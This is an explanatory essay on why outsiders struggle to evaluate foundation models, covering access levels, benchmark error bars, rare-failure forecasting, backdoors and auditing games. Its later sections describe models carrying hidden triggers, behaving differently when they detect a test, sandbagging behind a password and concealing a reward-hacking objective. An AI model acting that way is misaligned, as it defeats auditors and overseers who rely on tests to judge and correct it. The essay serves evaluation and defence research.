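# Why Foundation Models Are Hard to Measure from the Outside

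## What outsiders can see of a foundation model

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that the developer or its customers adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), choosing "foundation" because such a model is incomplete on its own and serves as the base for other systems. Most of the training needs no human labelling. A language model, for example, learns to predict a missing word from the words around it, and with enough text and computing power it also learns to translate, answer questions and do arithmetic. Any defect in the base passes on to whatever people build on it, which is one reason people outside the developing companies want to measure these models. Since 2020, however, they have mostly reached the strongest models only through an interface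 that the developer controls.

The usual measuring tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is often the percentage of items a model gets right, but it depends on the procedure as well as the model. For example, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) reports three scores for OpenAI's GPT-3 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The model scored 64.3% when it received only an instruction, 68.0% when it first saw one worked example and 71.2% when it saw several. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each option and compared the results. An outsider who sees only the text of an answer cannot repeat that calculation. Benchmarks also become less useful through what researchers call saturation, when the best models all score near the ceiling and the scores no longer distinguish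 them.

External evaluation is measurement by people who do not work for the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from verification, which means checking whether a particular claim by the company is true. The company's own staff have the knowledge to do both better, since they have the model, the data and the logs, but they have a conflict of interest. The company decides whether its model is safe enough to sell and also earns money from selling it, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. Outsiders have less of a stake in the answer but see far less of the system. Even so, government testers in Britain and the United States identified safety problems in unreleased models, and the developers then fixed them.

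### GPT-3 and its interface

OpenAI published a good deal about GPT-3. Brown and colleagues described eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and gave the internal dimensions of each. They also reported that 60% of the training examples came from a filtered scrape of the web, 22% from a second collection of web pages, 8% from each of two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia. OpenAI did not release the weights, which are the learned parameters, and nobody else can run the model without them.

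Instead the company opened an API, which let customers' software send text to the model and receive text back. OpenAI (2020) launched it on 11 June as a private beta. Customers had to request access, and OpenAI reviewed each software application before it went live. It could also cut off anyone whose use it judged harmful. A programme for academics started with "a very limited number of researchers" and drew tens of thousands of applicants. In September OpenAI (2020) announced that it would also license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products.

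Only a year earlier, OpenAI had handled GPT-2 differently. It released progressively larger versions and, after seeing no significant misuse, published the full weights, as OpenAI (2024) recalled in a comment to a US government agency. Researchers could also download BERT, the language model that Google was using in its search engine. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine, inspect any part of it and keep the same copy for years. According to Bommasani and colleagues, a large research community grew up around probing BERT and similar models in this way. Even with the weights, researchers lacked the dataset behind GPT-2, which OpenAI never released, and hardly anyone outside industry could afford to repeat the training of a large model.

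Users of the GPT-3 API could see much less. They knew the proportions of the training data but could not search the text. Brown and colleagues described the two book collections only as "internet-based books corpora", so outsiders could not check whether they contained a given book or test question. The developers did search for leaked test questions, and found that a bug had let some through. OpenAI also told users that it was "constantly upgrading" its technology, so they could not be sure which version they were using, and a score from June might not apply to the model that answered in September.

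Outsiders also couldn't see the model's internals, including its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Nor could they see its earlier checkpoints, the copies developers save during training, which would let a researcher see when an ability first appeared. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) lists checkpoints among the kinds of access that AI research uses, along with families of models that differ only in size or in later training. The API did let customers go beyond questions and answers in one way, by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on their own examples.

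### Black box, white box and outside the box

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapted and extended a set of terms from software testing that most discussions of access now use. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send inputs and see outputs. The evaluator can test, for example, whether a chatbot will explain how to commit a crime when the request is written as a story. A single explanation shows that it will, but the evaluator can't rule this out even after a hundred refusals, because the next prompt might still work.

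White-box access lets an evaluator read and change a model's weights and activations, fine-tune the model, and compute gradients, which show how a small change in one place would alter the result. Casper and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Without white-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for a slant. An auditor who has it can also train a separate classifier to guess, from the chatbot's activations alone, whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can tell, the chatbot probably lacks the information it would need to pander. Casper and colleagues call such tools imperfect, and a classifier may fail only because it is weak. Still, the failure is some evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander, which conversations alone are bad at providing.

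Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including training data, source code, documents and the results of the company's own tests. Auditors can use it to check whether a developer trained on abusive material, which they could not reliably learn by questioning the finished model. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used training datasets that found hateful and child-abuse-related content others had overlooked.

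Grey-box access covers the many levels between black-box and white-box access, where the evaluator sees some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each word of its answer.

Not everyone ranks these kinds of access in a simple order. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit but also points to its advantages: the same test works on any model regardless of its internals, the outputs reflect how the system behaves in practice, and deeper access brings more risk. This is consistent with Casper and colleagues, who agree that querying a model is useful but dispute that it is enough. Bucknall and Trager reviewed published research and interviewed AI researchers in 2023, and found that querying alone was enough for many evaluations at the time, though researchers doubted that this would last.

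### Three levels of access

"Access" also covers more than the model itself. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, split it into what evaluators may do with a model, what the company tells them about it and how long they have. They combined the three into levels, each including the one before, to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access under a European Union code of practice. The code requires signatories to offer outside evaluators such access but doesn't spell out what it is.

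| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access before release, with checkpoints, a version without refusal training, the model's written reasoning, and safety filters that evaluators can switch off | Standing instructions to the model, topics excluded from training, assertions about internal tests, design of the safety filters | At least 20 working days |
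| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities, choice of how the model picks its words, the filters' responses | Configuration of tools, detailed account of how the company ran its tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 working days |

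Charnock and colleagues describe AL1, in the first row, as black-box access with minimal information, but it gives an evaluator far more than a paying API customer gets. A customer tests the released product with its refusals and filters in place, and may mistake a refusal for an inability. An AL1 evaluator can remove the refusals and filters and test the model without them. So a company that says outsiders had "black-box access" could mean either of these two very different tests.

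In practice, outside evaluators have often had less access than even this level provides. Those who evaluated Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They think the companies could provide AL2. Their account relies on what companies and evaluators have published, so private arrangements may be more generous. The match between their levels and the European code is their own interpretation.

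The parts of a level also cannot replace one another. Even an evaluator with the complete training data would find it very hard to query a model and find a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how far a reader can trust an audit of a whole company. They place the best existing practice at the first level and consider the top two not yet feasible. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a more recent arrangement, the embedded assessment, which gives outsiders deep access to a company's infrastructure, staff and documents.

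### Why developers hold back

OpenAI gave three reasons in 2020 for selling access to its models instead of publishing them. The revenue would pay for research. The models were so expensive to run that few besides large companies could have used the weights. And OpenAI could respond to misuse through an API, but could not recall a published model. Its 2024 comment added an example of such a response, in which OpenAI and Microsoft detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. If the hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own hardware, where OpenAI could not see them.

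This is a good argument against putting weights on the internet, but it has much less bearing on whether a few vetted evaluators should look inside a model. Charnock and colleagues describe different objections to that kind of access. A skilled evaluator can use word probabilities to work out parts of a model's architecture, which is a trade secret. Activations and gradients might allow someone to reconstruct some of the weights. Evaluators who serve several companies may carry know-how from one to another, and supervising them takes up staff time.

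Casper and colleagues answer that evaluators could run white-box tests through a special interface or on the company's premises, so the weights would never leave its servers. They admit that nobody has yet built an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure. They also suspect that employees leak more know-how than auditors would, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other. That seems plausible, but they offer no measurements. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unresolved how to balance meaningful access with protection against theft and misuse.

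Researchers also have a more basic complaint, that scrutiny depends on developers' consent when developers decide who gets access. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as the public, and the few with more relied on companies' goodwill for it and sometimes for funding. Contracts were confidential, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Several of these researchers work for organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from wider access. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites earlier studies in which the developer had chosen the auditor for a supposedly external audit, paid for it and set its scope, sometimes with a right to block unfavourable findings.

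Researchers who work without a company's permission face other difficulties. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) describes researchers who could not tell whether their tests would violate a company's terms of service. Enforcement was often lax, but the uncertainty alone made them hesitate. Bucknall and Trager found that others had dropped whole lines of work because they could not get suitable access to the most capable models. Readers of the published evaluations therefore usually cannot rule out that a company has buried a damaging result, although none of this proves that one has.

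### HELM, an early common yardstick

Outsiders could learn a lot from queries alone if they gave every model the same tests. Before 2022 hardly anyone had done this. Developers chose their own benchmarks and their own ways of running them, and some prominent models had no test in common. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), first released in 2022, tested 30 models from 12 organisations under one protocol. Ten of the models were open, 17 had limited access, mostly through APIs, and three were closed to the public. Earlier work had tested each model on an average of 17.9% of HELM's 16 core tasks. HELM raised that to 96.0% and, where possible, measured qualities such as robustness and bias as well as accuracy. The queries to commercial APIs cost about $38,000, and the open models took about 19,500 hours of processor time.

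Outsiders could not download the weights of the most accurate models in the comparison, so the researchers could look inside only the weaker models, at least among those from 2022. The project also showed how much scores depend on the test format. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the right ending for a short passage, Meta's open model OPT scored 79.1% when the team presented each possible ending separately. When they listed the endings together, as in a school exam, it scored 30.2%, close to guessing. The best format for one model was not always the best for another, so giving every model the same format was not clearly fair.

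No testing protocol could reveal everything about the models. Liang and colleagues found that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model overall, but they could reach it only through the API and knew very little about how OpenAI had built it. They also had only a limited understanding of how far the test questions had appeared in the training data of any of the 30 models.

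## What can be proved by asking questions alone

HELM ranked 30 models by their scores, but a score is only an estimate. The 500 questions in a test stand in for all the similar questions its makers could have asked, and on a different 500 the same model would do slightly better or worse. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the ordinary statistics of experiments to this problem. If a model answers a share s of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

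√(s(1 − s)/n)

When a test's questions are drawn at random from a larger pool, the model's measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of its score on the whole pool about 95% of the time. Miller complains that developers usually print the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance.

### How big a lead has to be

Suppose model A scores 91% and model B scores 89% on the same 500 questions. The standard errors are 1.28 and 1.40 percentage points. If an analyst treats the scores as coming from two separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √(1.28² + 1.40²), or 1.90 points. The difference must exceed 1.96 times that, about 3.7 points, to be significant at the usual 5% level, so model A's 2-point lead is much too small.

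But both models answered the same questions, and some questions are hard for every model. The analyst can take out this shared difficulty by comparing the models question by question. Suppose the answers break down as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 440 | 15 |
| A wrong | 5 | 40 |

The models disagree on only 20 questions, or 4%, and A wins 15 of those. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and a split at least this lopsided would occur about 4% of the time. With Miller's formula for paired scores, the standard error of the difference drops to 0.89 points, so the same 2-point lead is significant.

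*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a standard version of this comparison, McNemar's test. If b is the number of questions only the first model gets right and c is the number only the second gets right, the statistic is (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c). Here it is 81/20, or 4.05, just over the 3.84 needed for significance. The researchers also released all 19 models' scores on each item, so anyone can rerun the comparison.

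An outsider who has only the two models' total scores can't tell whether A's lead is luck. On a 500-question test, scores of 91% and 89% are consistent with anywhere from 10 to 100 disagreements, meaning questions that only one model got right. If there were 10, all in A's favour, the lead would be very unlikely to be luck, but if there were 100, split 55 to 45, it could easily be luck.

An outsider can still roughly estimate the standard error of the difference between two models' scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on most benchmarks, the paired standard error of the difference is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. For two models near 90% on 500 questions, that is 1.3 points, so a lead has to exceed about 2.6 points to be statistically significant. A typical pair with these scores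 would disagree on about 9% of questions. The pair in the example is therefore unusually similar, and most pairs with the same totals would fail the test. Wang's data come entirely from tests that mark answers as correct or incorrect, so the rule may not hold for other kinds of scores.

One reason the simple formula can mislead is that questions often come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model on DROP after allowing for this grouping, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula.

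A different problem with short tests is that the usual error bars are too narrow. Many of the more demanding benchmarks are short because hard questions are expensive to write and check. FrontierMath has about 300 mathematics problems, and MLE-bench has 75 machine-learning competitions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a model gets every question right, because the standard error is then zero, as if the score were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or an older alternative, the Wilson interval, which for 20 correct answers out of 20 runs from about 84% to 100%.

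Leaderboards add a third difficulty, because they compare many models at once. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and if all twenty were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would show a false difference in nine or ten pairs on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six open models on 1,497 questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Claims that one model ranked above another held up only when the analysis paired the models' results by question and corrected for the number of comparisons.

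Detecting a small difference between two models can take hundreds of questions. In Miller's example, which assumes fairly similar models and no randomness in their answers, a tester needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. Asking each question several times also helps, because a model may answer differently each time. In another of Miller's examples, a 198-question test can detect a difference of 13.2 points if each model answers each question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. Someone who can see the model's word probabilities can remove this randomness in a single pass, at least on multiple-choice tests where the model answers immediately, but a black-box tester has to pay for repeated queries to reduce it.

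All these formulas treat the questions as random draws from a larger pool. Benchmark makers rarely choose questions that way, and error bars don't include the error that comes from choosing the wrong ones.

### Failures too rare to see

Safety testers often look for a failure that should never happen and find none. If a failure has probability p on each test, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n clean tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

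A thousand tests without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures over 10 million uses. The real number may well be zero, but a thousand tests can't establish that. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the general formula. To see a failure of frequency ε at least once with probability 1 − η, a tester needs ln(1/η)/ε random queries. For a one-in-a-million failure and 95% confidence, that is about three million queries.

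Even this assumes that the tests resemble real use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that engineers test mostly in dry weather and then sell to someone who lives where it snows. To put a number on the problem, he imagines two models that behave identically except on some trigger, where one is safe and the other isn't. Until the tester happens to hit the trigger, the two sets of answers look the same, and no analysis of them can tell the models apart. If the trigger appears in a share ε of test inputs and a share δ of real ones, then after m random queries the tester's estimate of the real-world risk will be off, on average and in the worse of the two cases, by at least

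(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

where L is how much worse the unsafe model behaves when the trigger appears, on a scale from 0 to 1. Take a trigger that appears in one test input in 10,000 but in one real use in ten, with L equal to 1. After 1,000 queries the average error is still at least 2.3 percentage points. Choosing the queries cleverly doesn't help if the trigger follows no recognisable pattern, since m queries then find it with probability at most mε, which is 10% here. Srivastava constructs these models to be as awkward as possible and doesn't claim that typical ones contain such triggers.

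In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from tests in which a model shows no failures. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal a hundred times and dangerous instructions on the next try. A single try will usually record a pass whether the prompt fails once in a hundred attempts or once in a billion. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each prompt's probability of failure, then examine how the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows.

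Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that, for large n, −log Q(n) shrinks as a power of n. A tester who knows how it shrinks between 100 and 1,000 prompts can therefore extrapolate to larger n. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 fails once in 10,000 tries and the worst in 1,000 fails once in 1,000 tries. Then −log Q(n) has fallen by a quarter. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in n, the worst prompt in 10,000 will fail about 0.6% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 2% of the time. In practice, the researchers fit the power law to the ten most dangerous prompts in their sample.

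The researchers tested this forecasting method on prompts asking Anthropic's models how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all such tests, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from average prompts. That is impressive for events that hadn't happened yet, but a tenfold error is large when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

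The method depends on strong assumptions. The test prompts have to come from the same source as the real ones, which is unlikely if attackers change their approach when something fails, and ten prompts have to be enough to reveal the shape of the tail. The researchers checked extrapolations only up to a factor of 1,000, while popular models answer billions of queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports good forecasts from a related method, but it used 30% of 7,725 prompts to predict the other 70%, which is a much smaller extrapolation.

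Outsiders would also find the method expensive. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence directly from the model's word probabilities. A tester who can't see those probabilities has to send each prompt repeatedly. The researchers tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, collecting at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. A developer can afford this and has logs of real prompts to draw on. An outside evaluator with a week of API access and no logs would struggle both to collect enough answers and to find realistic prompts.

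### Why a score is a lower bound

A correct answer to a hard problem shows that the model can solve it, unless the model guessed luckily or saw the answer in training. If the model fails, the tester may have asked badly. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show its best performance, and small differences in how they do it can matter a great deal. For example, someone who tested OPT only in the worse of HELM's two HellaSwag formats would have concluded that it could barely do the task.

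So a capability score is best read as a lower bound. The interval around the 91% in the earlier example, roughly 88.5% to 93.5%, covers only chance variation in one way of running the test. The same model might score 96% with a better prompt, more time to reason or a tool it knows how to use.

Repeating a question can change the result of a test. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. The second figure may matter more to a programmer who can check every answer automatically, or to a criminal who needs only one working recipe. Jones and colleagues found that repeating prompts that were usually refused sometimes produced useful instructions.

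When testers can only ask questions, positive findings are much easier to defend than negative ones. Wang remarks that nobody would object to a sample size of one if a model solved an important open problem. But a tester who reports that a model can't help build a weapon has to persuade readers that they tried hard enough, and there is no formula for how much effort is enough. This is even harder for API customers, who can't switch off refusals and safety filters. Similarly, the worst behaviour testers have found in a model is a lower bound on the worst thing it will do.

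### Backdoors that no query can find

More effort can fix weak elicitation, but some hidden behaviour cannot be found with any realistic effort. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this with tools from cryptography. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company has added a backdoor that lets it get any loan approved by making a tiny change to the application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. It can then sell this service to applicants.

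The backdoor works through a digital signature, a code that anyone can use to check who wrote a message but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered digits contain a signature, which the model checks. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the honest model. To trigger the backdoor by testing, the bank would have to forge a signature. Goldwasser and colleagues show that even a tester who can query the original and altered models side by side can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. Catching some fraudulent applications doesn't help either, because nobody can use them to make new ones.

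The proof assumes a malicious trainer, a signature scheme that nobody can break, and a tester with limited computing power. It covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and does not directly address language models that write long answers. Still, the argument barely depends on how the original model works, and a long prompt has room for a hidden signature, so in principle the danger probably applies to language models too. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a working signature check by accident, so the theorem matters much more to someone who distrusts the developer, or anyone else with access to the training, than to someone worried about honest mistakes.

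Having the weights does not guarantee finding a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors in two types of model that stay hidden even from someone with the complete model and its training data. The trainer follows the normal procedure but tampers with the random numbers used at the start. The proof depends on these types of model, which are far simpler than a modern language model.

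Many attacks on language models work by poisoning, which means slipping examples into the training data that teach the model to misbehave when it sees a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters matched this argument. The attack and the defence both succeeded when the rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

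This result helps a defender who has the weights and a supply of known triggers, but a query-only auditor has neither. Kaneko explicitly doesn't address how to find the first triggers, which is the hard part. The result also doesn't cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights, as a dishonest developer could.

Two other results from 2026 need no cryptography. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that two models can have different weights yet give identical answers to every possible question, so even unlimited testing can't distinguish them. The same further training can then change them in different ways, and one may start to misbehave even if the new training data are harmless. The proof holds under mild technical conditions and relies on models having more parameters than they need, which is a fair description of large language models. It shows that such hidden differences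 are possible but doesn't estimate how often they occur. Anyone testing a service that the developer keeps updating therefore has to test it again after each update.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if a model can detect when it is being tested, no finite number of conversations can establish whether it is well-behaved in general. The researchers also built an example from Meta's Llama-3 that looked the same as a well-behaved model in standard black-box tests but followed different rules elsewhere. Because they made it respond to explicit signs of a test, the example shows that the problem can exist in a real language model, but not how common it is.

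### Providers who recognise an audit

The results so far assume that the provider answers every query with the same model, but a dishonest provider may not. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) examines services that explain their decisions. A lender, for example, could reject someone because of their ethnicity but say the reason was their income. The paper proves that one request can never expose such a lie, because the provider can always invent an explanation that fits a single decision. Two requests might expose it, if another applicant with the same income gets the loan. Such contradictory pairs must exist, but in a practical test the chance of finding one was low. The proof covers remotely run classifiers. Language models also give reasons for their answers, and API users cannot independently check whether those reasons had anything to do with the answers.

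Godinot and colleagues treat the audit as a game in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024). The platform answers the auditor's questions with one model and may then switch to any other model that would have given the same answers. The audit establishes less when many different models meet this condition. In the game, the platform declares in advance what type of model it uses, such as decision trees, which sometimes lets the auditor ask fewer questions. For a language model with billions of parameters, the declaration would rule out very little, because such a model can learn to give the required answers to a few thousand prompts and behave differently on the rest. Real providers are also less constrained than the platform in the game, since outsiders seldom repeat all the original questions later.

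A provider may be able to cheat an audit by changing very few answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) considers an auditor who sends 400 queries, half from each of two groups, to see whether a model favours one of them. To hide a difference of one percentage point, the provider has to change two answers. The auditor can mix in control questions to which they already know the model's real answers, but with 100 of these the chance of catching the two changes is only about 39%. The paper proposes retrieving answers cryptographically, so that the provider can't tell which ones the auditor is checking. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) pessimistically assumes that the platform can spot all the audit queries, and has the auditor look for answers that are implausible given what they already know about the subject. This method works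 only as well as the auditor's prior knowledge, and the auditor is likely to know little about a new language model.

These studies mostly deal with yes-or-no decisions and fairness, where an auditor can define a wrong answer precisely. They mainly assume that the provider controls the answers and may be able to tell who is asking. This fits commercial language models well, because evaluators usually log in with an account and benchmark questions are often public. None of this is evidence that a provider has cheated by treating auditors differently. But if an auditor wants a result that holds even when the provider is dishonest, the auditor has to hide the audit or get some commitment from the provider about the model.

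An auditor can verify more with a small number of queries if the model's owner cooperates. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol in which the owner claims, for example, that the model gives acceptable answers to a certain share of generated prompts. The owner runs the many evaluations needed to support the claim, and the auditor checks far fewer, which saves money when people have to grade each answer. The claim must be about one fixed model, so the protocol offers no protection if the owner later runs a different one.

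Even when the provider is honest and the auditor is careful, an audit gives only a narrow guarantee. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a method that uses few queries to set upper and lower limits on a language model's measured unfairness, which an auditor could treat as a certificate. The researchers warn that such a certificate applies only to the chosen measure, the kind of prompts used, and the time of the test.

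## Experiments that give auditors different access

The proofs about backdoors and dishonest providers concern worst cases, so they do not show how much an auditor gains in practice from looking inside an ordinary model. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that the gain is large, and later experiments tested parts of that argument.

A black-box auditor has to guess which inputs matter, and Casper and colleagues expect such an auditor to miss jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and backdoors in particular. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

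White-box access should make the search more efficient. Gradients let an auditor calculate which changes to a prompt would make a bad answer more likely, while a black-box auditor has to choose changes largely by guesswork. Fine-tuning can bring back harmful abilities that the developer tried to train away, which proves they were still there. Outside-the-box access saves time because finding the right settings for a fine-tuning run can take weeks, and the developer has already done that work. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box attacks work well against language models, and that people writing prompts by hand devised some of the most effective ones.

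Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, make much the same argument about general-purpose AI (GPAI). They compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope, which assumes that auditors can already interpret what deeper access shows them. Like Casper and colleagues, they argue from research on individual techniques. Testing whether auditors find more with deeper access requires planting a known flaw in a model and letting them look for it.

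### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025, described in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training by exploiting mistakes in the scoring instead of doing what the developers wanted. Marks and colleagues also trained the model to conceal this objective, but three of the four investigating teams found it.

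One technique from that work needs no access to the model's internals. The auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information when it answers as an assistant may still reveal it when it writes in another role.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which shows that people can find a hidden objective that a model has learned to conceal. But four attempts are too few to estimate a success rate well. Even if all the teams had been equally skilled and equipped, the 95% Wilson interval would run from 30% to 95%. Four teams are also far too few to separate the effect of access from that of talent or luck, and the organisers can't repeat the game with the same people, who now know the answer.

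*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model conceals its abilities and does worse on a test than it could. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests models), the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag.

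The password let the organisers check that a sandbagging model had the ability it was hiding. With the password, the model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test, and the improvement had to be statistically significant under McNemar's test on 100 questions. Some of the models had harmless oddities, such as switching languages, so an auditor who flagged everything strange would also flag models that weren't sandbagging.

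A blue team of similar size then spent 160 person-hours on the five models. Its members read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are small classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's activations. They classified one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and labeling all three honest models as sandbaggers. In a second phase, with another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

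Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time and at most two right half the time. The game therefore can't establish that the blue team was worse than guessing, or that permission to train helped. The team had also worked on the same models for 160 hours before the second phase, so extra time and familiarity could easily explain one more correct answer. Taylor and colleagues say that the game offers no statistical guarantees.

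The game gives some support to Casper and colleagues. The transcripts and prompts made the honest models look guilty, and the blue team relied on them too heavily. The probes correctly pointed to one sandbagging model across many tests, but they also raised false alarms, and the team found them hard to interpret and therefore hard to trust.

Training worked much better for restoring ability than for detecting sandbagging. After training on a single correctly answered question from the test, every sandbagging model recovered its full performance. Honest models sometimes improved too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to know what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models this way before measuring them. An outsider would need fine-tuning access to do the same, which Charnock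 and colleagues place at the second of their three access levels.

The method failed to restore a model's performance when the demonstrations came from tests on which the model wasn't sandbagging. All the tests had clear correct answers, which many questions about dangerous abilities do not. A model that underperforms because of a password may also be easier to restore than one that does so to pursue its own goal. But the game may have been unusually hard in another respect, because the red team trained the underperformance directly into the models, as a malicious developer might. The auditors therefore had no chance of catching a model planning it in its written reasoning.

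### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Human auditors are scarce and can play each game only once, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one per model. One model flatters every user, one subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

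Each behaviour comes in four versions, which makes 56 models. The researchers planted the behaviour either with example conversations that show it or with fictional documents that describe the model as having it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target and write the target's standing instructions, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After producing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged that at least one described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of target model and tool.

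Three of the black-box tools change what the target has to write. The investigator can begin the target's answer, have the target write the user's next message, or give it plain text to continue outside the chat format. In the "assisted" versions, a second AI model writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results.

| Added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate over all models |
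|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Any of the three writing tools, unassisted | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Beginning the answer, assisted | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's message, assisted | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, assisted | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Altering activations to make the target more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

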